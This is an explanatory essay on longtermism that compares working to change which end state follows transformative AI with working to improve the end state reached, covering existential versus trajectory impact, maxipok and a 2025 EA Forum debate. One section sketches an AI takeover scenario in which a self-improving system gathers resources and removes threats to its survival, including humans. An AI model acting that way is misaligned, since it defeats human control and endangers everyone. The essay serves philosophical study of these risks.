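# Changing which long-term future AI leads to, or improving the one we get

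## Long-term value, lasting end states and advanced AI

An end state, or attractor state, is a condition of civilisation that, once reached, very probably lasts for an extremely long time. Human extinction is the clearest example. Some philosophers think that advanced AI could bring civilisation into an end state within the lifetimes of people alive today. Humanity might die out, lose control of its future to AI systems, fall under the permanent rule of a few people, or settle into a lasting order in which many groups share power.

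People who want the far future to go well can try to change how likely each end state is, for instance through research that makes an AI takeover less probable. They can also try to make a given end state better, for instance by getting good laws and institutions in place before anything becomes permanent. Both kinds of work draw on the same limited pool of money and talent, and people who agree that the far future matters enormously still disagree about which kind should get more of it.

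### Expected value and longtermism

Nobody can say which end state will come, so the arguments use expected value. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. No ticket ever pays £3, but someone who bought ten thousand such tickets at £2 each would almost certainly make a profit.

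Greaves and colleagues estimate the number of future people in the same way. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the long scenario contains 10^17 people, and a 0.1% chance of it adds 10^14, or 100 trillion, to the expected number. That is more than 10,000 times the present population. Almost all of the expected number comes from this unlikely scenario. The largest future that a person takes at all seriously tends to dominate such estimates.

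Longtermism is roughly the view that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral ..." (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, in *Essays on Longtermism*). The argument for it combines the size of the future with the moral premise that a harm or benefit matters equally whenever it occurs. Given a choice between sparing one person from torture in ten years and sparing two people from it in a hundred years, with no other consequences, a longtermist would spare the two.

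In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger version. They argue that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They let the far future begin about a hundred years from now. Their thesis covers how a society or a donor spends money and how a person chooses a career, but not every choice in daily life. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney note that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

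The strength of the case depends heavily on the expected number of future beings. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with a search for the remaining undetected asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. If the expected number of future beings is 10^24, which they regard as a cautious figure, each $100 spent on the search is worth 300,000 lives. At 10^18, it is worth 0.3 lives, still more than bednets. At 10^14, which assumes humanity stays on Earth and never creates digital minds, it is worth 0.00003 lives, far less than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill argue that work on AI would beat bednets even at 10^14, but they concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI estimate.

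The asteroid calculation also depends on the moral assumption that each additional happy life is a gain. On a person-affecting view, which values improving people's lives but not creating additional happy people, extinction would be much less of a loss. Greaves and colleagues reply that people who hold this view can still be longtermists, because we can also change the likelihood of lasting conditions other than extinction. If powerful AI systems come to make important decisions and then endure indefinitely, their values will affect how well future lives go, whoever those lives belong to. Someone indifferent to the number of future people may still care a great deal about how well those people live.

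### What makes a state last

A vast future gives us a reason to act only if we can predictably influence it. The effects of most actions fade until they no longer change the expected value of the far future. Philosophers call this washing out. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a green in gusty wind. While the ball rolls around on the grass, a small push makes little difference to where it will be an hour later. But a push that decides whether the ball drops into a hole has a lasting effect, because a ball in a hole stays there.

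Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state precisely. Let S be the set of all fine-grained states the world could be in at a single moment, so that the history of the universe is a path through S. A persistent state is a subset A of S such that, if the world is now in A, the expected time it stays in A is extremely long. Their 2019 draft called these "attractor states", a name many writers still prefer.

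Because A is a set, the world can keep changing while staying in it. Cities can rise and fall, and whole cultures can disappear, without the world leaving the state in which humanity exists. A state can also meet the formal definition even if it will probably end soon, because the definition uses expected duration. For example, a regime with a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and a 99% chance of collapsing within a decade has an expected duration of about ten million years. The everyday sense of "end state" is narrower and covers only conditions that will very probably last.

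The definition gives conditions under which an action's effects do not fade. There must be at least two persistent states that differ significantly in value. The world must not yet be in any of them, but it might settle into one in the foreseeable future, and people must be able to act now to change the probability that it settles into a better one. The better state need not be close to the best possible one, because a small difference in value at each moment adds up to a large one if it lasts for millions of years.

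Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill also count the existence of humanity as a persistent state, because its expected duration is vast despite the risks. This pair fits their recipe only loosely, because humanity already exists and the open question is whether it will continue to.

A ceasefire, by contrast, may save thousands of lives, which is reason enough to work for one. But it leaves the armies and the grievances in place, and many ceasefires break down within months or years. Unless a ceasefire happens to prevent something irreversible, the world in ten thousand years would be about the same with or without it, as far as anyone can predict.

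### Four end states after transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Four end states that might follow it come up repeatedly.

The first is extinction with no successor. Humans die out, perhaps through an engineered pandemic or a war fought with new weapons, and no AI civilisation replaces them. This outcome can vary less than the other candidates, though its value would depend partly on whether animal life on Earth survives.

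AI takeover is the permanent loss of human control to AI systems whose goals humans did not intend. In the scenario that Greaves and MacAskill describe, a human-level system designs better versions of itself until it far exceeds human ability. It then gathers resources and removes threats to its survival, because both help with almost any goal, and this leads it to eliminate or permanently suppress humans. The AI might go on to settle other star systems and run an enormous workforce of other AIs, whose welfare matters morally if they are conscious. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, also mention the possibility that an AI disempowers humanity but conserves the species, much as people conserve giant pandas.

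A few people could rule permanently if an authoritarian country developed superintelligent AI first, with a long enough lead to dominate the world. AI police could then stop any rebellion, and an AI army could rule out a coup. Death has ended many dictatorships, but Greaves and MacAskill point out that a ruler could hand power to an AI successor with the same goals, and software can copy itself indefinitely. An AI would then be in charge, as after an AI takeover, but it would be pursuing goals that a human chose.

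In a lasting plural order under human direction, many people and groups keep real power and go on deciding how to live. MacAskill and Assadi sketch an attractive version that they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion happy people live at any time and are free to choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. A plural order could also be much worse, for example if its members shared power among themselves but denied any protection to the digital minds that do most of the work. Of the candidate end states, this one's permanence is the hardest to take for granted, since it lasts only as long as no group is both willing and able to seize control.

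Each of these labels covers many possible futures, because it identifies who is in charge, if anyone, but leaves open most of what makes a future good or bad. MacAskill and Assadi observe that the value of a world under one dictator could lie anywhere between the worst possible and the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. A humane dictatorship might therefore turn out better than a callous plural order, even if plural orders are better on average. The value, or quality, of an end state is the average value of all the futures that could fall under its label, weighted by their probabilities. It can change while the odds of reaching that end state stay the same.

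### Existential catastrophe and trajectory change

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as either the extinction of intelligent life that originates on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Humans are only one possible kind of such life. Human extinction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, as MacAskill and Assadi stress. A global totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes would qualify even if billions of people lived under it. If humans died out but left behind AI descendants with rich and happy lives, that might not be an existential catastrophe.

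The four end states do not correspond exactly to this concept. Extinction with no successor is an existential catastrophe on any reading. An AI takeover usually is too, but that depends on what the AI does with the future. Whether permanent rule by a few people is one depends just as much on what the rulers do. Authors also disagree about how large a loss must be to count as drastic.

The term trajectory change comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. By the world's trajectory he means a rough summary of how the future unfolds, which one can picture as a collection of graphs with time along the bottom and something important, such as wealth or happiness, up the side. He separates three kinds of benefit that a good action can have:

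- Proximate benefits are the fairly short-run and predictable ones, such as a blind child's recovered sight.
- Speeding up development means that things which would have happened anyway happen sooner. A saved child may go on to help the country's economy grow very slightly faster.
- A trajectory change alters the course of the future itself.

Beckstead's historical examples show how speeding up progress differs from changing the trajectory. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mostly brought the date forward. The United States Constitution could easily have been different, and it became hard to change once in force, so writing it changed the trajectory, at least on the scale of centuries.

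Simple arithmetic shows why this matters to longtermists. Suppose a civilisation will last until a fixed date a billion years from now and will spend nearly all of that time at a steady level of value. Making all its progress arrive one year early gains about one extra year at that level, while making it 1% better at every moment gains the equivalent of ten million years. The second figure assumes that the improvement lasts for the whole period and that nobody else would have made it anyway.

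Beckstead treats preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of trajectory change. Many later authors keep the two apart, using "trajectory change" only for lasting differences in how the long-term future goes that come about in ways other than preventing such a catastrophe. An example would be values that last as long as civilisation does and make a surviving civilisation somewhat kinder than it would have been.

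### How near the transition looks

Some of the best evidence from late 2026 is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an evaluation nonprofit, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI now helps with the research. The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, but adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers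 described signs that this could change soon.

If the transition is that close, people have to decide now where to put their effort. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, favours whatever most reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe. Beckstead doubted that this always does the most good, since modestly improving a future in which civilisation would have survived anyway might do more good than slightly reducing the risk of catastrophe. Should people who care about the long-term future try to change which end state civilisation is likely to reach, or improve the one it does reach?

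## Telling the two aims apart, and the arithmetic that joins them

One action can serve both aims. An international agreement to slow AI development might make a takeover less likely. It might also give people more time to decide how to treat digital minds, which would improve the future if no takeover happens. To compare such an action with others, we need to know how much of its benefit comes from each effect.

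### Splitting an action's value in two

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for the simplest case, which sorts futures only by whether they contain an existential catastrophe. Let b be a baseline action, which MacAskill and Assadi define as wasting the time or money one controls. Let x be some better use of that time or money. P_x is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if one does x. K_x is the expected value of the future if one does x and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for b.

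Suppose that a future with a catastrophe has a value of zero, whatever one does. The expected value of the future is then P × K, and the overall impact of x is the difference it makes to that product:

P_x × K_x − P_b × K_b

Adding P_x × K_b and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it lets us regroup the terms:

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact, which is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the baseline value of survival. They call the second term its trajectory impact, which is the change in the value of survival multiplied by the new probability of avoiding catastrophe.

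The two terms can have opposite signs. In one of their examples, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. If K_b is 1 and there are no other risks, P rises from 0.99 to 1, so the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. K falls from 1 to 0.95, so the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The net effect is −0.04. The world government would break even if it made civilisation only 1% less valuable.

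When an action raises both P and K, some of the gain comes from the combination. Suppose P rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and K from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises expected value from 0.40 to 0.54. The extra chance of survival adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at the old quality, and the extra quality adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 at the old chance of survival. The remaining 0.01 is the improvement in futures that would otherwise have ended in catastrophe. The formula counts this 0.01 as trajectory impact because it multiplies the change in K by P_x rather than P_b. An equally valid formula, (P_x − P_b) × K_x + P_b × (K_x − K_b), gives the same total but counts the 0.01 as existential impact. For one extra researcher or donor, the choice hardly matters because both changes are tiny and their product is even smaller.

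A more serious complication is that K is an average over all the futures without a catastrophe, so it can change even when no future gets better or worse. Suppose P is 0.8 and K is 0.5, and an action shifts one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to permanent rule by a few people, a future worth only 0.1. The true gain is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. But the existential impact is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, because it treats the added futures as if they were of average quality, and the trajectory impact is about −0.004, because the added futures lower the average. The action only added some poor futures to the surviving ones, but someone who looked only at the trajectory impact might conclude that it had made the surviving futures worse.

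### More than two end states

Distinguishing more end states removes this distortion. Let p_i be the baseline probability of end state i and v_i its value, and let p_i′ and v_i′ be the same quantities after the action. With Σ standing for a sum over all the end states, the action's overall impact is

Σ (p_i′ − p_i) × v_i + Σ p_i′ × (v_i′ − v_i)

The first sum is the gain from changing the odds, with each end state valued as it was before. The second is the gain from making the end states better, with each one weighted by its new probability. In the rescued-catastrophe case, the first sum is 0.001 and the second is zero, which is correct because only the odds changed.

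Since the probabilities must add up to one, an end state can become more likely only if others become less likely. The first sum therefore depends only on the differences in value between end states, not on which outcome we set to zero. The general formula also drops the assumption that all catastrophes are worthless so, unlike the two-term version, it can include work that would make an AI takeover less bad if one happened.

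Suppose, using invented numbers, that transformative AI could lead to four end states: extinction, with a probability of 5% and a value of 0; AI takeover, with 25% and 0.02; permanent rule by a few people, with 20% and 0.2; and a lasting plural order, with 50% and 0.4. The expected value is 0.245. Suppose a reform of democratic institutions then moves two percentage points of probability from rule by a few to a plural order, and raises the value of a plural order from 0.4 to 0.41. Changing the odds adds 0.02 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.004, and improving the plural order adds 0.52 × 0.01 = 0.0052, so the expected value rises by 0.0092.

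If extinction and AI takeover are the only outcomes on this list that count as existential catastrophes, the reform leaves the probability of catastrophe at 30%. The whole 0.0092 is then trajectory impact, including the 0.004 that came from changing the odds. So changing which end state we reach can leave existential risk unchanged. Someone who works against permanent dictatorship is trying to change the end state, but reduces existential risk only if such a dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe.

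The many-state formula is also partly arbitrary, because we choose how finely to divide the end states. Suppose half of all plural orders would protect digital minds and be worth 0.7, and the other half would not protect them and would be worth 0.1. The average is 0.4, as before. A campaign raises the protective share from 50% to 60%, which lifts the average to 0.46 and expected value by 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. If we count "plural order" as one end state, the campaign improves that state. If we count plural orders with and without these protections as two end states, the campaign moves five percentage points of probability from the unprotective state to the protective one, for the same gain of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

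At one extreme, each complete history of the future could be its own end state. Its value would then be fixed, so the second sum would always be zero and every action would work by changing the odds. At the other extreme, "whatever happens" could be the only end state, and every action would work by improving it. The useful divisions lie in between, with labels that match things people can work on separately, such as who controls the future and what they do with it.

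### Where catastrophe begins

Existential and trajectory impact depend in the same way on where we draw the line around catastrophe. Consider a simple spread of possible futures, each with a value given as a share of the best one:

- 20% of futures are worth 0
- 40% are worth 1%
- 30% are worth 10%
- 10% are worth 80%

The expected value is 0 + 0.004 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.114.

Suppose that only the worthless futures count as catastrophes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.8, and the expected value of the future if we avoid it is 0.114 ÷ 0.8 = 0.1425. These are S and F in a model by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, which multiplies the chance of surviving by the value of surviving. Now suppose that every future worth less than 20% counts as a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one drops to 0.1, and the value if we avoid it rises to 0.8. Their product is only 0.08. The other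 0.034 of expected value comes from futures that now count as catastrophes, so catastrophes as a group are no longer worth nothing.

Next, suppose someone can move one percentage point of probability from a worse kind of future to a better one. The gain depends only on the two values, but the description changes with the line:

| The move | Gain in expected value | If only worthless futures are catastrophes | If all futures below 20% are catastrophes |
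|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1% | 0.0001 | Catastrophe less likely | Catastrophe less bad |
| From 1% to 10% | 0.0009 | Survival better | Catastrophe less bad |
| From 10% to 80% | 0.007 | Survival better | Catastrophe less likely |
| From 0 to 80% | 0.008 | Catastrophe less likely | Catastrophe less likely |

Under the narrow definition, the move from 10% to 80% is trajectory impact. S stays at 0.8 while F rises from 0.1425 to 0.15125, so the gain is 0.8 × 0.00875 = 0.007. Under the broad definition, the move is existential impact, because the gain comes from a lower probability of catastrophe. The simple formula then gives 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which is slightly too high because the futures that left the catastrophe group were already worth 10% each. Subtracting their original value, 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, gives 0.007 again.

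Two people could therefore agree on the probability and value of every possible future, yet one could put existential risk at 20% and the other at 90%. Which label to use is a matter of convention, but the size and persistence of the gain don't depend on that choice. If the better futures fell back to 10% within a few centuries, nearly all of the 0.007 would disappear under either label. The example cannot show whether anyone can make the third move, or whether it is harder than the fourth.

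The label does matter to anyone who follows a rule that mentions it. Under the narrow definition, someone who tries only to make catastrophe less likely, as maxipok recommends, would see no benefit in the third move. They would also rate the first and fourth moves equally, although the fourth is worth eighty times as much as the first. Under the broad definition, they would rate the third and fourth moves equally, which is much closer to the truth.

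### Rival thresholds

Bostrom doesn't say how large a loss of potential must be to count as "drastic" in his definition. If losing four-fifths of what was possible is drastic, then the futures worth 10% are existential catastrophes, however pleasant they are for the people in them.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works through several more exact definitions. She begins with the extinction of the human species and revises it in several ways. The heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever we do, so only premature extinction can be the problem. Nothing need be lost if equally intelligent and sentient successors replaced Homo sapiens, or if people settled other planets before Earth became uninhabitable. The revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

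This still leaves out some outcomes that worry people about as much. Besides permanent tyranny, Greaves lists a nuclear war that reduces humanity for ever to a small population living at subsistence level, and climate change that permanently lowers the number of people Earth can support. She therefore uses extinction as a benchmark and counts any event about as bad as premature extinction or worse. The benchmark works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad. She notes that some person-affecting views, views that put reducing suffering first, and worries about what humans do to other species all cast doubt on whether extinction would be that bad. People with these views or worries may still want a word for permanent tyranny, and she leaves open what benchmark they should use.

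An event can also be bad in hindsight without having been bad in expectation, and vice versa. One definition Greaves considers counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. On that definition, nobody living under a new world dictatorship could be sure that a catastrophe had happened, because the regime might fall. Helping a stranger across the road could turn out to be an existential catastrophe if it changed who was later born and so led to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange, though perhaps correct. She therefore considers definitions based on the loss of expected value, which depend on what one could reasonably predict.

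Measuring a loss by expected value or by potential can give quite different answers. In the example above, the future has an expected value of 0.114. If civilisation then settled permanently into a future worth 10% of the best one, the expected value would fall to 0.10, a loss of about 12%, which few people would call a large fraction. But if we measure potential by the best future, the same event would destroy 90% of it. The two figures differ because most of the expected value came from a one-in-ten chance of something much better. Greaves suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that the two approaches are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential", in which case it is a mistake to measure potential by the best future.

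MacAskill and Trammell define a near-worthless future numerically in the *Supplement* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They set 100% at the value of a future that is better than 99.99% of the possibilities, according to one's own probabilities. A future is near-worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and civilisation survives, in their sense, if nothing has essentially guaranteed such a future. They rejected a threshold of exactly zero. A world run by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth precisely nothing, so under that threshold almost all current work on AI takeover would have counted as improving the future and almost none of it as helping civilisation survive.

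Applied to the same spread of futures, the three approaches give three different levels of existential risk:

| Test for catastrophe | Futures that count | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 percentage points of zero (Forethought) | Worth 0 | 20% |
| Loss of a large fraction of expected value (Greaves) | Worth 0 or 1% | 60% |
| Loss of most of the best possible value (one reading of Bostrom) | Worth 0, 1% or 10% | 90% |

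MacAskill and Trammell's number makes their definition exact, but how the definition classifies a future still depends on a person's views about what is possible and good. Someone might think value is proportional to the resources a civilisation uses, and that the best futures settle millions of star systems. For that person, a happy and peaceful civilisation that never leaves the solar system is worth less than a thousandth of the best future, and so counts as a failure to survive. Someone who thinks a few billion happy lives already capture most of what matters would call the same civilisation a near-complete success.

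The test also counts a future as survival if its value is far below zero, as a future full of suffering may be. MacAskill and Trammell notice a similar problem if aliens would otherwise have made good use of distant stars. An AI that took over and covered those stars with worthless structures would leave the universe much worse off than if Earth had simply gone silent, so its takeover would have a strongly negative value and technically count as survival. They refuse to argue for improving the future "simply by reclassifying attempts to prevent AI takeover" as work of that kind. For such comparisons, they reset zero to the value of a takeover by non-sentient AI that spreads through space in pursuit of some worthless goal. Preventing the takeover then counts as helping civilisation survive, as most people would expect.

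### The 2025 debate on the EA Forum

These differences caused trouble when a large group tried to vote on the question. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. For a debate week there in March 2025, *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) asked users whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures where we survive. Users answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the first option. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, since digital minds may account for most of the future's value. Another footnote limited the second option to efforts that don't work by reducing extinction risk.

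Under the first footnote, an AI that killed every human and then carried on by itself would count as one of "us", so this would not be extinction. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), the researcher Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. He struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors, and he thought asteroids and similar threats were unlikely. He also suspected that most work on existential risk was not aimed at preventing this kind of extinction.

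MacAskill suggested asking instead whether this century might bring a point of no return. In his scenario, a disaster kills humans and most other mammals, no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves again, and all life dies out within about a billion years. He put the chance of that at 1% to 5%. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen guessed that the answer depended mainly on engineered pandemics and on whether anything like human intelligence would evolve again, which he thought might well be unlikely.

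Others objected to treating the AI as a survivor. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligent AI, thought the AI probably would not matter morally. He put the chance that it would wipe out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless governments enforced such a halt. David Manheim thought a takeover by non-sentient AI was the most likely default, partly because nobody knows how to create sentience. Tremlett himself said one of the main extinction scenarios he had in mind was a world with no humans and many non-conscious AI systems. Moorhouse's figure and Colbourn's differ about a hundredfold, and much of the gap could come solely from whether AI counts as a survivor. Someone who accepted all of Colbourn's predictions about AI could still give Moorhouse's answer, as long as the AI outlived us.

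The confusion affected the votes. William Kiely wrote that the footnote completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly for reducing extinction risk. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but he followed the footnote, classed most of that risk under the value of futures in which "we" survive, and voted the other way. Another user asked whether he had misread the scale. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing with the statement but said he would lean towards agreeing if it were about existential risk instead of extinction.

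Tremlett considered amending the footnote so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a moral judgement into the definition, so people with different values would disagree about whether an extinction had happened. He also asked what would follow if a small part of the AI had a little moral value. Greaves had pointed out another problem with any test based on the AI's own sentience. A non-sentient AI that replaced humanity might create many other beings with very good lives, in which case its takeover need not be an existential catastrophe.

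The forum received about 370 votes. The closing summary, *Best of*, shows the final result only as an image and doesn't give the number of people on each side. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because Kiely and Cotton-Barratt were in effect answering different questions.

Cotton-Barratt suggested instead using a division MacAskill had proposed between four activities: making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all, making human control of that future more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. He would have grouped the first two together and contrasted them with the last two. That matches the many-state formula, with extinction, human control and AI control as the end states. The first two activities change the probabilities of those states, while the last two change their values. On this division, preventing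 an AI takeover counts as changing the probabilities whether or not the AI is sentient, and its sentience affects only how much the change is worth.

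## The maxipok principle and the assumption behind it

Many longtermists took their answer from maxipok long before the 2025 debate. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who followed it strictly would ignore how good an OK outcome was. Bostrom's argument for it began as an argument about how fast technology should advance.

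### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost if humanity settles space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. If the people were minds running on computers powered by the stars, about 10^38 lives would be lost with each century of delay.

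Bostrom concluded that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", even though these numbers seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress. A delay loses only a little of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In a future that lasts a billion years at a steady level of value, 10 million years is 1% of the total. A one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, so a precaution that takes a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion.

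The ranking is less clear on a person-affecting view. Bostrom reckoned that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. Some of those people might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of space settlement, if researchers learned to halt ageing in time. They would lose that chance if humanity went extinct, but also if they died of old age while waiting for safer technology. Someone with this view therefore has to balance speed against safety, whereas Bostrom thought a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

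The argument compares safety only with speed. But if civilisation survives, a lasting 1% improvement is also worth 10 million years of a billion-year future, as much as removing one percentage point of risk. A longer or larger future increases both gains in the same proportion, so it favours neither. Bostrom's calculation leaves out this alternative because it counts worthwhile lives but doesn't measure how good they are. It gives a strong reason to prefer lasting effects to temporary ones, but no reason to prefer safety to an equally large and lasting improvement.

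### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom extended his conclusion beyond utilitarianism. He argued that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much expected value that reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for such cases.

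Beckstead responded the same year. He reconstructed the argument as five premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. The expected scale of humanity's future influence is astronomically large.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large too.
3. If the expected value of the future is that large, what matters most is to maximise humanity's long-term potential.
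4. Some of our actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If maximising long-term potential matters most, and some actions reduce existential risk by that much, then what we should do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore, what we should do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead objected to the fifth premise, which holds only if reducing existential risk is the most effective way to increase humanity's potential. The first four premises don't establish that. He agreed that preventing extinction would be far better than improving social norms in a way that made the future a millionth better. But even if extinction is the bigger problem, the next year of work could do more good if spent on social norms, either because extinction risk is much harder to influence or because many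 people are already working on it.

He proposed replacing the fourth and fifth premises:

- Some of our actions can be expected to change the world's trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount.
- If maximising long-term potential matters most, and some actions change the trajectory by that much, then what we should do depends mainly on how our actions change the trajectory.

Beckstead counts preventing a catastrophe as one kind of trajectory change, so anyone who accepts the original argument should also accept his broader version. The reverse doesn't hold, so his version is more likely to be right. It is also less useful, because people who follow it would know to look for lasting effects but not where to find them.

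Beckstead thought his version favoured broad work, such as improving education, science and political institutions. People can list specific catastrophes and plan against each one, but they often cannot foresee which events will change the trajectory in smaller ways. For example, nobody could have predicted the long-run effects of Jesus's life. Beckstead admitted that this unpredictability also makes it extremely hard to estimate how much good broad work does, and he did not claim that broad work was always better.

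Bostrom replied in an email that Beckstead published with his essay. Bostrom wrote that anyone can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, but that a principle weakened to "do what is best" gives no guidance. He also pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state.

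He agreed that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If many futures are about equally likely and their values vary continuously, the calculation has to be more complicated. But he considered extinction "quite dichotomous", and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course.

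Bostrom also conceded that global values and coordination might affect the long-term outcome by degrees, and that reducing the chance of futures worse than nothing is obviously important. He added that maxipok is neutral between direct and indirect methods. Someone could follow it by improving education, if that turned out to reduce existential risk more than asteroid defence does. Beckstead's case for broad work is therefore compatible with maxipok.

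They still disagreed about how much futures without a catastrophe differ in value. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. He argued that the astronomical size of the future cannot by itself make reducing existential risk the top priority unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilisations will end up close to the best outcome.

### Making the assumption precise

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns Bostrom's condition into an exact claim, called Dichotomy, about the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the possible values of that difference form two tight clusters, one of futures worth little or nothing and one of futures worth a great deal, with very little probability in between. This has to hold whatever anyone does, so Dichotomy would be false if futures fell into two groups only because nobody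 had yet tried to bring about anything in between.

MacAskill and Assadi also define maxipok more precisely, as the claim that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. The claim has the same structure as Greaves and MacAskill's thesis that every near-best option is also near-best for the far future.

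Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. In invented units, a biosecurity programme has an existential impact of 100 and no trajectory impact, while a constitutional reform has an existential impact of 40 and a trajectory impact of 55. The reform is near-best overall, with a total of 95, but it has only 40% of the greatest available existential impact. If this were one of the highest-stakes decisions, it would be a counterexample to the precise claim.

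Even if the precise claim is true, choosing the action with the greatest existential impact can be a serious mistake. Suppose a harsh security programme has an existential impact of 100 but a trajectory impact of −60, and a milder one has an existential impact of 99 and no trajectory impact. The milder programme is the only near-best option overall, and it has 99% of the greatest existential impact, so the claim holds. But someone who maximised the chance of an OK outcome would choose the harsh programme and do 40 units of good instead of 99. The precise claim justifies discarding options that do little about existential risk, but not automatically picking the option that does most.

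Dichotomy alone does not imply maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions, which they consider fairly innocuous and do not challenge:

- People can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster.
- Any gain from moving the future within a cluster is very small compared with the difference in value between the clusters.

If all this is true, they argue, trajectory impact can contribute only a very small part of a near-best action's value, so the action must also be close to near-best in existential impact.

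However, the word "meaningfully" involves an unstated assumption about how easily people can improve good futures. Suppose catastrophes are worth 0 and good futures are worth between 0.95 and 1. Turning a catastrophe into a good future gains at least 0.95, while moving a good future from the bottom of its range to the top gains only 0.05. If both changes are equally easy to make, preventing the catastrophe is at least 19 times as valuable. But an action certain to raise good futures from 0.95 to 1 could still do more good than one that made catastrophe one percentage point less likely. So the argument also assumes that people can't improve good futures vastly more easily than they can prevent catastrophes. Beckstead objected that nobody had shown this.

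### When safety makes the future worse

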